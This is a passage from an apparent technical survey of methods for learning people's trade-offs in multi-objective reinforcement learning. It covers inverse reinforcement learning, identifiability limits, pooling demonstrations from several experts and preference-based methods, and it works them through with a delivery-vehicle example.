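Separating the two types of expert does not seem to explain this advantage. Over 50 repetitions on mixed demonstrations, MOCI's average error was 0.0267 when it treated all the demonstrations as coming from one type and 0.0233 when it used two types, a small difference given standard deviations above 0.03. The model with two types fit the runs slightly better but was only marginally better at finding the forbidden tiles. The earlier methods assume that the reward is already known, so the larger gain over them may come from learning the reward weights from the demonstrations.

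MOCI is also hard to apply to the robots on which Lin and colleagues tested PDOA, because it has to add up the probabilities of all possible runs. This is practical on a grid with a known map, but not for a robot with continuous movements and only a fixed dataset. MOCI cannot represent a total cost budget either, because it rules out constraints on any state that an expert has visited even once. If an expert occasionally exceeded a speed limit, MOCI would treat that speed as always permitted.

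## What demonstrations cannot reveal about weights

If a driver follows policy B, is an expert and has a linear utility, the driver's speed weight is between 0.364 and 0.667. Every weight in that range leads to the same driving, so recording more trips would not narrow the range. PDOA and DWPI still return a single weight vector, and they cannot check whether the driver is an expert with a linear utility.

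### Many weights fit the same behaviour

How much a demonstration narrows down the possible weights depends on the task. In the treasure task, an agent that collects the tenth treasure could have any treasure weight from 0.51 to 1.00. In a task where every change in the weights slightly changes the best behaviour, one could identify the weights almost exactly from a perfect demonstration.

A wide range does no harm while the available policies stay the same. But suppose the driver's true weight is 0.6, the learner estimates 0.515, the middle of the range, and a new road makes another policy possible, E, with returns (9,3.5). Its utility is

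$$u_E = 9w + 3.5(1-w) = 3.5 + 5.5w$$

which exceeds B's utility of $6 + w$ when $w$ is above 5/9, or about 0.556. The driver would now switch to E, while the learner would keep driving like B. If every weight in B's range is equally likely, there is a 37% chance that the learner is making this mistake.

The mistake reduces utility by at most 0.5 here, because E's returns are close to B's. If the differences between their returns were ten times as large, the loss would be too.

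This ambiguity has been known since the first work on inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. For a driver who follows B, this rule gives a speed weight of exactly 0.5, where B beats both A and C by 1.5. That result is not evidence that the driver's weight is 0.5 rather than 0.6.

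*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what even unlimited data would leave undecided. An optimal policy identifies the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal, so for the vehicle, the whole range of weights remains possible. An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more, if mistakes that lose more reward are rarer in a known way.

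For example, suppose the driver picks a policy for each trip with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is its utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the driver picks the best one. With $\beta = 1$, the driver's choices would be:

| Speed weight | Trips like A | Trips like B | Trips like C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 15% | 69% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 34% | 62% | 5% |

A perfect driver would follow B every time under either weight. The imperfect driver occasionally takes trips like A and C, which distinguish the two weights, and with enough trips the learner could estimate both $w$ and $\beta$.

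Skalse and colleagues' general results are more pessimistic than the vehicle example because their analysis allows any reward function. They prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, a reward learned in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another where actions have different effects. When the reward for each objective is known, only the learner's weights can be wrong, and a demonstration of B limits how wrong they can be.

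The best remedy is a demonstration in a different situation. One expert trip after the new road opens shows which side of 0.556 the driver's weight is on. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest combining data from several environments. Storing the range of plausible weights also helps, because the estimate of 0.515 alone does not show that a new demonstration is needed for E.

Asking the driver whether they would prefer returns of (9,3.5) or (7,6) could supply the missing information before the new road opens. What such comparisons can identify depends on how people make them. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove that if people judge each clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. If people instead compare the total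 reward within each clip, as is usually assumed, this guarantee fails in several cases, including when their answers contain no noise.

### Trade-offs that no weights select

Some behaviour does not fit any linear weights. Suppose a driver always follows a policy F with returns (4,7). Like the earlier policy D, F is not dominated by A, B or C, but no linear weights make it the best choice.

This is again because a mixture of B and C beats F. Following B in four runs out of seven and C in the other three averages about (4, 7.71), so a driver who cares only about long-run averages has no reason to choose F.

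A driver who cares about each trip might have a good reason to choose F. If every delivery needs a speed return of at least 3 to arrive before the shop closes, C fails on three days out of seven, while F always arrives on time and saves more energy than B. Randomising may also be unacceptable for other reasons. Grand-Clément points out that in healthcare it would leave part of a treatment decision to a random number generator, which is hard to justify to practitioners.

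A method that assumes linear weights will still return weights when given demonstrations of F. F comes closest to being optimal at a weight of 4/11, where it falls about 0.45 short of the best utility. An optimal vehicle never drives like F, and because B and C tie at this weight, a tiny error in the estimate determines which of those two it drives like. A policy trained partly by imitation could do better if its dataset contains runs of F labelled with similar weights.

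The shortfall of 0.45 is a useful sign of a poor fit. A learner that can estimate the returns of other policies could calculate the smallest shortfall over all weights and report a poor fit if it is well above zero. Economists have related tests. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) gives a set of linear inequalities that have a solution exactly when several agents' choices under a shared budget fit some weighted sum of concave utilities. But a poor fit does not show whether the driver has a different kind of utility or drives poorly.

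### Experts with non-linear utilities

Demonstrations can also fail to reveal that a utility is non-linear. Suppose a driver wants to maximise the smaller of the two returns and chooses among A, B and C without randomising. The driver picks B, whose smaller return is 6. This choice fits a linear weight of 0.515 perfectly. If a new policy with returns (20,5) becomes available, the learner values it at 12.7 and switches to it, but the driver would keep B because 5 is less than 6.

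Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward for each step can rank all policies in the same way as a multi-objective rule only if that rule is a linear weighting. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes:

- giving one objective strict priority over another
- maximising the worst-performing objective
- counting how many objectives reach a threshold
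- maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold

Their result concerns the ranking of all policies, including poor ones. It is easy to construct a reward that makes one deterministic policy optimal, for example by rewarding the vehicle whenever it takes the action F would take. Such a reward would reproduce F's driving, but it would not show how much speed the driver would give up for energy on a new road.

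Non-linear utility can also make the driver's actions depend on the past. A driver who wants to balance the two totals might accelerate at a junction when the trip has been slow, and coast at the same junction when it has been fast. Roijers and colleagues note that the best policy under a non-linear utility may have to change over time or choose actions at random. When PDOA uses isolated transitions, it has no record of what happened earlier in the trip, so the two actions would look like contradictory evidence about one fixed weight.

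It also matters whether the driver cares about the utility of the average outcome or the average utility of individual outcomes. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes thousands of videos and cares about average power use and delay. A patient who is treated once cares about the result of that treatment. The two criteria agree when utility is linear but can favour different policies when it is not.

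Some non-linear effects can be captured by adding a reward to the reward vector. For example, a hard collision may be far more dangerous than several gentle bumps with the same total force, so designers could add a reward that penalises the injury risk of each impact, which makes the utility linear in the new reward. Mertens and colleagues explain that this works for effects within a single step but generally not for those that depend on the total over a trip or the average over many trips.

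They also argue that one task can involve all three timescales. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to tasks that expose them to toxic substances. A high dose in one day can be harmful, but so can a high total over a month or a high average over several months. They point out that existing methods do not optimise for all of these at once, and inferring such a utility from behaviour would be harder still. For utilities that depend on returns, Hayes and colleagues describe a method of asking the user to compare outcomes and fitting a flexible curve to the answers, using the fact that more of each objective is always better.

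### When the expert is not an expert

Suppose a driver cares mainly about energy, with a speed weight of 0.2, but never learned to drive economically. The driver aims for C but gets B's returns. A learner that assumes the driver is an expert treats this lack of skill as a sign of caring less about energy. It infers a speed weight of about 0.515 and drives like B, which gives the driver a utility of 6.2 instead of the 8 that C would give.

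Allowing for random mistakes does not solve this. Under the model in the table above, a driver with a weight of 0.2 would follow B on about 14% of trips, and one with a weight of 0.5 would do so on about 69%. After ten trips that all look like B, the odds favour 0.5 by nearly 8 million to one. The model treats mistakes as independent, but this driver makes the same mistake every time. DWPI's noisy training examples have the same limitation.

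Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two unknowns, a reward and a *planner*. The planner is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour. Without assumptions about the planner, we therefore cannot infer anything about the reward from behaviour.

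The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They find three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person gets a reward for each action they happen to take, and always takes the action with the most immediate reward.
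- The person gets a penalty for each action they happen to take, and always takes the action with the least immediate reward.

All three explanations are short because they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, in which the person has the negative of the true reward and fails to pursue it in exactly the way that produces the same behaviour.

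These results assume that the learner knows the person's complete behaviour and the environment, and that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what is rational.

Inferring weights is easier, because non-negative weights on known objectives rule out a driver who wants to waste energy or who wants nothing. But the first argument still applies. For every speed weight from 0 to 1, some planner produces B, so without an assumption about the driver's skill, the demonstration does not even narrow the weight to the range from 0.364 to 0.667. This ambiguity, unlike the one in the new-road example, may remain even if the learner observes the driver in many situations.

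Every method therefore relies on an assumption about how people pursue their goals, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*. PDOA assumes the demonstrator acts much like PDOA's own trained policy would under the right weights. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses how far a demonstrator can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferred reward becomes wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) argues that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate, so it matters how large an error a method can tolerate.

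A simple check would be to ask the driver to save as much energy as possible on one trip, however long it takes. If the returns are still (7,6), B is the limit of the driver's skill and reveals little about the weights. This check also relies on the normative assumption that the driver understood the request and tried to follow it, but that is easier to accept than the assumption that the driver drives perfectly.

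### Several experts in one dataset

Demonstrators may want different things even if they are all experts. Suppose half the demonstrations come from a driver with a speed weight of 0.9, who follows A, and half from one with a weight of 0.1, who follows C. With enough data, a policy that imitates the pooled recordings earns the average of the two drivers' returns, (5,5). This policy is dominated by B, which returns (7,6), even though both drivers are optimal for their own weights.

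Averaging the drivers' choices equally in every situation can be even worse. For example, two drivers start on a road with a depot three junctions away in each direction. One always heads west and the other always heads east. Each move between junctions subtracts one point from both objectives, and reaching a depot adds (13,3) in the west or (3,13) in the east, so the drivers score (10,0) and (0,10). A vehicle that picks a direction at random at every junction takes an average of nine moves instead of three and scores an average of (−1,−1), which is worse than either driver on both objectives.

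*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) proves that this failure can persist with unlimited data. In the paper's worst case, another policy beats the pooled one on every objective by a third of the highest possible return. Pooling is less harmful when the experts are neighbours on the Pareto front. For example, the average of A and B is (8.5,3), and no mixture of the three original policies dominates it.

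A method that infers weights could handle the first example better than imitation. If it inferred the average weight of 0.5, the vehicle would drive like B, giving the first driver a utility of 6.9 and the second 6.1, compared with 5 each from the pooled policy. But each driver would get 9 from a policy of their own. PDOA also might not infer the average, since its single-peaked distribution could fit only one of the drivers.

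The safest approach is to keep each expert's demonstrations separate, but this leaves less data for each expert. In May 2026, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues published a compromise called Multi-Output Augmented Behavioral Cloning (MA-BC). It compares the demonstrations to find every state in which two experts took different actions. It then trains one policy per expert, using all of that expert's data plus the other experts' data from states with no observed disagreement. If two drivers turn different ways at one junction but drive identically on the motorway, each policy learns the junction from its own driver and the motorway from both.

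This works well if experts with different aims still act alike in most states. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues offer some support for this condition by proving that two neighbouring policies on the Pareto front are connected by a chain of policies on the front, each differing from the last in only one state. But the experts may be far apart on the front, and even neighbouring policies may differ in many states.

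Their guarantee bounds $\varepsilon_\ell$, roughly the margin by which some other policy could still beat the learned policy for expert $\ell$ on every objective:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = \frac{1}{e(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\frac{C_\ell\, K_{\text{same}}}{N} + \frac{K_{\text{diff}}}{N_\ell}\right)$$

Here $K_{\text{same}}$ is the number of states in which all the experts agree, $K_{\text{diff}}$ is the number of other states, $N$ is the total number of recorded actions, and $N_\ell$ is the number from expert $\ell$. The factor $C_\ell$ is large if expert $\ell$ often visits some state in which all the experts agree but which is rare in the pooled data.

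Suppose two experts provide equal amounts of data and disagree in 10 of 100 states. If they visit the agreed states equally often, $C_\ell$ is 1 and the expression in brackets is $90/(2N_\ell) + 10/N_\ell = 55/N_\ell$. Training on each expert separately would give $100/N_\ell$, so MA-BC reduces the bound by 45%. If one expert visits an agreed state that the other never visits, $C_\ell$ is 2 and this reduction disappears. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method that returns a policy for each expert can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

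MA-BC was tested on the treasure task, a resource-gathering task and a slippery maze, with two demonstrators who each cared about only one objective. Imitating the pooled data never reached the Pareto front, however much data was used. Training on each expert's data separately reached it, and MA-BC reached it with less data. MA-BC's advantage grew when the starting positions were made more random, so that the experts' paths overlapped more often.

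In a fourth test, the researchers simulated a drone with one fast and one economical controller. In a continuous task, no two recordings contain the same state, so MA-BC shares data between states that are close enough. A looser definition of "close" helped when data were scarce but introduced errors when they were plentiful. The researchers used the true controllers, which would be unknown in practice, to calculate which actions counted as compatible, and their guarantee does not cover continuous tasks.

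MA-BC can reproduce several experts' trade-offs without inferring weights, but a user who wants a trade-off that falls between the experts' would still need a weight-conditioned policy. MA-BC assumes that every expert is on the Pareto front. Its main version also requires each demonstration to be labeled with the expert who produced it, though an extension removes the need for labels.

### An objective missing from the reward vector

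A driver may also care about an objective that is missing from the dataset. Suppose the delivery vehicle carries fragile parcels, and the driver gives a weight of 0.5 to speed, 0.1 to energy and 0.4 to smoothness. The dataset has no rewards for smoothness, so the learner has to explain the driving using speed and energy alone. The table includes a new policy, made possible by a motor that recovers more energy but brakes harshly.

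| Policy | Speed | Energy saved | Smoothness | Driver's utility | Learner's estimate at $w = 0.515$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Harsh braking | 5 | 12 | 0 | 3.7 | 8.4 |

Before the new motor arrives, the driver chooses B. The learner infers that speed and energy matter about equally, although the driver cares five times as much about speed. It mistakes the driver's preference for smoothness for a preference for saving energy, because the policies that save more energy also drive more smoothly.

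The inferred weight reproduces the driver's choice among the first three policies, so it seems correct. With the new motor, saving energy no longer goes with driving smoothly, and the learner switches to harsh braking, which the driver likes least of the four policies. Better inference from the same demonstrations would not prevent this, because B fits the two-objective model perfectly.

Omitting smoothness would be harmless if it always equalled energy saved. The driver would then in effect weight speed and energy at 0.5 each, and a learner that inferred those weights would make the right choice for any new policy. The danger depends on how reliably the missing objective correlates with the recorded ones, and data from before the change may not show when that relationship will stop holding.

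Demonstrations under varied conditions can expose the problem. Suppose the same driver carries bricks and no longer cares about smoothness. Speed still matters five times as much as energy, so the two-objective weight on speed is 0.833 and the driver follows A. The inferred weight moves from below 0.667 to above it even though only the cargo changed, which suggests that the reward vector leaves something out.

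Someone then has to identify the missing objective and calculate its reward for every recorded transition. This is possible for smoothness if the dataset contains the vehicle's speed at each moment, since harsh braking shows up as a sudden drop in speed. It may not be possible for other objectives, such as how safe pedestrians felt as the vehicle passed.

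## Other ways to learn what people want

Weight inference works only for objectives that the dataset records. Other methods infer the reward itself without recorded objectives, either from demonstrations or from people's answers about which of two behaviours is better. Most of them need more from people or from the environment than weight inference does.

### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Many rewards explain the same behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning needs a rule for choosing among them. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* considers every probability distribution over runs that has the same average feature totals as the expert's runs. It picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that assumes least beyond those averages. If the environment has no randomness, this distribution is

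$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\boldsymbol{\theta} \cdot \mathbf{f}(\tau)}}{Z(\boldsymbol{\theta})}$$

where $\mathbf{f}(\tau)$ contains the feature totals of run $\tau$, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ contains a weight for each feature, and $Z$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible runs. (MOCI, the method for inferring forbidden states, uses the same formula.) To fit $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, the learner raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model predicts, lowers the others, and stops when the averages agree.

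Suppose the features are speed and energy saved, and a driver makes 20 trips, of which 6 are like A, 13 like B and 1 like C. The best fit is $\boldsymbol{\theta} \approx (0.616, 0.437)$, which gives a speed weight of 0.585 after rescaling. The sum of the two numbers, about 1.05, measures how reliably the driver picks the best policy. If all 20 trips had been like B, there would be no best fit, because doubling any $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ in B's range would improve the fit.

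Because speed and energy are recorded here, this is just another way of inferring weights. To infer an unknown reward, researchers replace the weighted sum with a neural network. They then need a substitute for $Z$, since nobody can add up every possible run of a robot. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues developed in 2018, trains two networks against each other. One learns a reward $\tilde r$ and uses it to estimate the probability that a recorded step came from the expert and not from the learner's policy $\pi$:

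$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{\tilde r(s,a,s')}}{e^{\tilde r(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The other is the policy, which trains on $\tilde r - \log \pi(a \mid s)$ until its steps are indistinguishable from the expert's. At that point $D$ is one half, so $\tilde r$ equals the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes the action. If a driver coasts at a junction 80% of the time and accelerates 20% of the time, the learned rewards are −0.22 for coasting and −1.61 for accelerating. In this simple form, the reward describes what the driver does but not why, so it may be of little help on a new road. It is much like Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanation in which people are rewarded for whatever they happen to do.

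### A range of policies from two experts

AIRL normally reproduces one expert. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) uses it to build a range of policies from recordings of two experts who favour different objectives. The recordings contain states and actions but no rewards.

Their method, ParIRL, first runs AIRL on each expert separately, which gives two rewards and two policies. It then infers two new rewards that lie between the old ones, trains a policy on each, and repeats the process with the new pair. To place a new reward $\tilde r$, it adds a penalty to the AIRL objective:

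$$\sum_{j=1}^{2} \left(\epsilon_j - d(\tilde r, \tilde r_j)\right)^2$$

Here $\tilde r_1$ and $\tilde r_2$ are the old rewards, $d$ is a distance between reward functions, and $\epsilon_j$ is the target distance from the new reward to $\tilde r_j$. The two target distances add up to the distance between the old rewards, which is the smallest total that the triangle inequality allows. If the old rewards are 1.0 apart, one new reward might have target distances of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other 0.9 and 0.1. The new rewards are then about 0.8 apart, and the next round looks for rewards between them.

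Blending the recordings would be simpler but worse. If one expert drives like A and the other like C, imitating an equal mixture of their recordings scores about (5,5), as with the pooled drivers in the previous section. A reward halfway between a speed reward and an energy reward makes B the best policy, even though neither expert drove like B. ParIRL can find B because it trains its policies by interacting with the environment, which an offline learner cannot do.

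Finally, Kim and colleagues train a diffusion policy that takes a weight vector as input, using runs from all the policies. They label the policies with weights in ascending order, so a weight of 0.5 selects roughly the middle of the sequence, which may not be the best policy when both objectives count equally.

The researchers compared ParIRL with AIRL trained on mixtures of the two demonstration sets and with an agent trained on the true rewards. The table gives hypervolumes in the paper's units.

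| Task | AIRL on blends | ParIRL | ParIRL with diffusion policy | True rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 | 6.06 |
| Swimmer | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 | 5.60 |
| Cheetah | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.09 |
| Ant, speed and energy | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 6.30 |
| Ant, two directions | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 | 6.78 |
| Car, three directions | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.79 | 2.89 |

On the five tasks with two objectives, the diffusion policy's hypervolume was on average 9.8% below that of the agent with the true rewards. The difference ranged from 21% below on the first Ant task to 4% above on Cheetah, so that agent is not really the upper limit that the paper calls it. The choice of distance between rewards also mattered a great deal. Kim and colleagues used EPIC, which ignores certain changes to a reward that never alter the best policy. When they used the mean squared difference instead,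 ParIRL's hypervolume on the second Ant task fell from 5.37 to 2.28.

The demonstrations recorded in a driving simulator came from a "comfort" driver who never changed lanes and a "sport" driver who overtook often. The closer a policy between the two was to the sport driver, the more often it changed lanes and the faster it drove.

The paper also bounds how much utility a policy can lose, based on the distances between rewards. The derivation appears to treat the rewards inferred from the two experts as the true objectives, so the bound would not cover errors in inferring them.

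### What recorded objectives add

Unlike PDOA, ParIRL needs no recorded rewards and only two sets of recordings, but it has to train by interacting with an environment. It would suit a team that has a good simulator but no way to measure its objectives. A hospital that isn't allowed to experiment could only use something like PDOA, which would learn from the hospital's detailed records.

Recorded objectives also make the result easier to use in new situations. People can apply a speed weight of 0.6 to any new route if they can estimate its speed and energy use. A reward network trained on old routes has to extrapolate to new ones, and nobody can inspect it to see how much weight it gives to energy use.

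On the other hand, a learned reward can include things that nobody thought to record. Suppose one expert is in a hurry and the other is saving energy, but both brake gently because they carry fragile parcels. If AIRL captures this, both learned rewards favour gentle braking, and the rewards in between should too. A method given only speed and energy would miss this preference, as in the harsh-braking example. But ParIRL's user can only move between the two experts, so someone who wants gentler braking than either expert's can't get it by raising a weight.

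### Asking which of two trips is better

People who cannot demonstrate a trade-off may still recognise a good one. In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, a person compares two recorded behaviours and picks the better one. The standard model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For trips that follow B and A, it gives

$$P(\text{B over A} \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (u_B - u_A)}}$$

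where $u_B$ and $u_A$ are the policies' utilities at speed weight $w$, and $\beta$ is the person's reliability, as before. If the utilities are equal, each answer has a probability of one half.

In the vehicle example, $u_B - u_A = (6 + w) - 10w = 6 - 9w$, which is positive when the speed weight $w$ is below about 0.667. If the person never makes mistakes, one answer choosing B over A therefore rules out every higher weight, and one choosing B over C rules out weights below 0.364. Together, the two answers leave the same range as an expert demonstration of B.

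Real answers are less conclusive. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and every speed weight is equally likely beforehand. An answer in favour of B raises the probability that the weight is below 0.667 from 67% to 89%. If the person also prefers B to C, the probability that the weight is in B's range is 58%, up from 30% before either answer.

Asking people to compare two options helps to infer their weights when one option is better on one objective and worse on the other. If one trip is better than another on both speed and energy by the same amount, the model predicts the same answer for every weight, so the answer provides no information about the weights.

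### Learning the objectives from comparisons

With recorded rewards, the only unknown in these comparisons is the weight. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat the rewards as unknown and the weights as given. In their method, Pb-MORL, a teacher sees two short clips together with a weight vector and picks the clip that is better under those weights. A neural network learns a vector of rewards $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ that predicts the answers:

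$$P(\sigma_1 \text{ over } \sigma_0 \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{G_1}}{e^{G_0} + e^{G_1}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{r}}(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

where $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the clips. A weight-conditioned agent trains on the learned rewards at the same time and supplies new clips for the teacher.

Changing the weights from one question to the next separates the objectives. When all the weight is on speed, the answer depends only on speed, and the same holds for energy. Mu and colleagues also show that comparing policies on one objective at a time is enough to find the whole Pareto front, including policies such as D that no linear weights select, because these comparisons show directly whether one policy dominates another.

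It is doubtful whether people could answer such questions. The teacher has to judge a clip as somebody with a speed weight of 0.3 would, then as somebody with a weight of 0.7 would, which requires the understanding of weights that people seem to lack. The teacher also has to give 3,000 answers in each of many rounds, since the published settings use 300 pairs of clips and 10 weight vectors per round. Mu and colleagues used a computer program that calculated every answer from the true rewards.

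Pb-MORL achieved about as much expected utility as the same learning algorithm trained on the true rewards, both on the treasure task and on a six-objective task about choosing fruit. It did better on a simulated energy-storage system and on a simulated highway, where the performance of the agent trained on the true rewards fell sharply during training and recovered slowly.

Mu and colleagues attribute this advantage to comparisons being a more flexible guide than rewards. But the program's answers contained only information already in the true rewards, so the advantage must come from how training went. The learned rewards may have been easier to optimise. The results come from one algorithm and five random seeds, so they do not show that comparisons are generally better than accurate rewards.

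### One reward model per person

Pb-MORL trains one model on all the answers, so if they come from people who disagree, the model has to average over contradictory labels. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each person and treats those rewards as the objectives. For example, a robot might have hidden rewards for speed, jump height and energy, which two teachers weigh differently. The agent then learns to trade off two objectives, the first teacher's satisfaction and the second's.

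The agent explores without any reward at first, to collect varied clips for the teachers to compare. It then alternates between updating the reward models and training six policies with different weights on the teachers. After each update, it recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience. LEMUR leaves the choice of compromise to the teachers, who receive the set of policies and have to pick one.

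Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR on four simulated tasks, again mostly with programs as teachers. On a hopping robot, its hypervolume was 3.67 million, compared with 2.27 million for Pb-MORL. On the other three tasks, the difference was within the variation between random seeds, and Pb-MORL had the higher average on two of them. LEMUR's policies were more evenly spread along the front on average, though often with large variation.

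LEMUR was also compared with methods that learn a single policy. For each teacher, the comparison used the return of whichever policy in LEMUR's set served that teacher best. This measure favours sets over single policies. A set containing only policies A and C would score 10 for a teacher who wants speed and 10 for one who wants energy, while a method that learned only policy B would score 7 and 6, even if both teachers would settle on B. The comparison with Pb-MORL avoids this problem because both methods had six policies.

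LEMUR's main version also receives each teacher's weights on the hidden rewards, and it varies them slightly from question to question, as Pb-MORL does. In an additional experiment, the team removed this information and trained ordinary reward models on the answers alone. They report that LEMUR still learned good compromises. That version is closer to how one would use the method with people.

The number of answers was also more realistic. The standard setting used 3,900 per teacher, but 260 were enough for adequate policies on a running robot, and performance held up reasonably well when up to 15% of the answers were wrong. Team members then acted as the teachers, with instructions to prefer either fast running or calm, low-effort movement. Each teacher answered 200 questions in under 30 minutes, and LEMUR learned policies with visibly different gaits. The teachers knew the method, and there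 were no true rewards to score the result against, so this test shows only that the procedure is workable.

MORAL, one of the baselines, uses AIRL to infer each teacher's reward from demonstrations and then keeps that reward fixed. On the hopping robot, its returns rose and then steadily declined, probably because the policy reached situations in which the fixed reward was wrong. LEMUR can collect new feedback about those situations, but an offline learner could get feedback only about the runs it already has.

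### Answers of "I can't compare them"

A person choosing between two options may not know how much an objective such as speed matters. In most experiments, researchers force an answer or discard the question. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) allow four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. They argue that "incomparable" can be a rational answer and that it shows where objectives conflict.

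The model gives each answer a score, and the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its score. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the vector of differences between the two runs on each objective, $\bar{\delta}$ the average of its entries, and $d$ the number of objectives.

| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| First is better | $d\bar{\delta}/2$ |
| Second is better | $-d\bar{\delta}/2$ |
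| Equivalent | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma \lVert \boldsymbol{\delta} - \bar{\delta}\mathbf{1} \rVert + b$ |

The last score grows when the run gains on some objectives and loses on others. The constants $\alpha$ and $b$ describe how readily a person gives each of the last two answers, and $\gamma$, which is not a discount factor here, describes the person's sensitivity to conflict between objectives. $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is (−3,6) for B against A. With $\alpha = 1$, $b = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$, the scores are 1.5, −1.5, 1 and 4.45, so the person answers "incomparable" about 92% of the time.

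This makes learning harder. With one objective, fitting a linear reward to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model is a convex problem, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model of the four answers with sensible limiting behaviour makes the problem convex. Convexity fails because differences of (−10,10) and (10,−10) can both make two runs incomparable, while their midpoint, (0,0), makes the runs equivalent. Training can therefore stop at a poor solution, and Drago and colleagues' bound on the resulting error grows with how often people answer "incomparable".

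The other difficulty is that the individual objectives may not be recoverable from the answers. Under this model, unlimited comparisons always identify the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, they also identify each one, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers. A policy that is best for nearly equal weights on the learned objectives is still Pareto-optimal for the true ones. This guarantee weakens for more unequal weights with three objectives, and Drago and colleagues describe it as vacuous beyond that.

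This ambiguity does not arise if the dataset records speed and energy. The fourth answer, not deciding, also makes it harder to infer weights, because someone who would choose B if pressed provides much less evidence about their weights by not deciding. It is more suitable for a committee that has not settled its trade-off and wants to see a range of policies first.

### Learning what values mean

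Some objectives, such as fairness or sustainability, have no agreed measurement. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the problem into two tasks. In *value grounding*, experts compare behaviours on one value at a time, and the learner fits a reward that measures that value. In *value system identification*, the learner observes an agent's choices and infers how the agent weighs the values. The second task is weight inference with learned rewards instead of recorded ones.

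The paper gives an example with two routes. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability values the city route at −5.6 and the motorway at −5.4, and so takes the motorway although it is slower. The driver would choose the city route only if efficiency counted more than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability, so someone who saw only this choice might wrongly conclude that the driver cares more about sustainability.

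They use comparisons for the first task because demonstrations mainly distinguish the best behaviour from everything else. A reward that reproduces the fairest decision may still rank two unfair decisions wrongly, and those rankings matter when the learner has to trade fairness against another objective.

The method assumes that people agree on what each value means and differ only in how much weight they give it. This is plausible in some professions, but two people who argue about fairness may be using different definitions. If one means equal shares and the other means shares in proportion to work, no pair of weights on a shared measure of fairness describes them both. The method also assumes that agents choose rationally according to a weighted sum of their values, with positive weights, so, like PDOA, it has difficulty with unskilled demonstrators. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluated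 it on a simulated firefighting task and on route choice in a network based on Shanghai, where the values were correlated and therefore harder to separate. They left for future work the question of how well such a model describes real people.

Learning separate weights for each person requires a lot of data. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group people with similar weights and learn one weight vector and one policy per group. For each pair of runs, a person says which is better overall and which is better on each value, so two values require three answers per pair.

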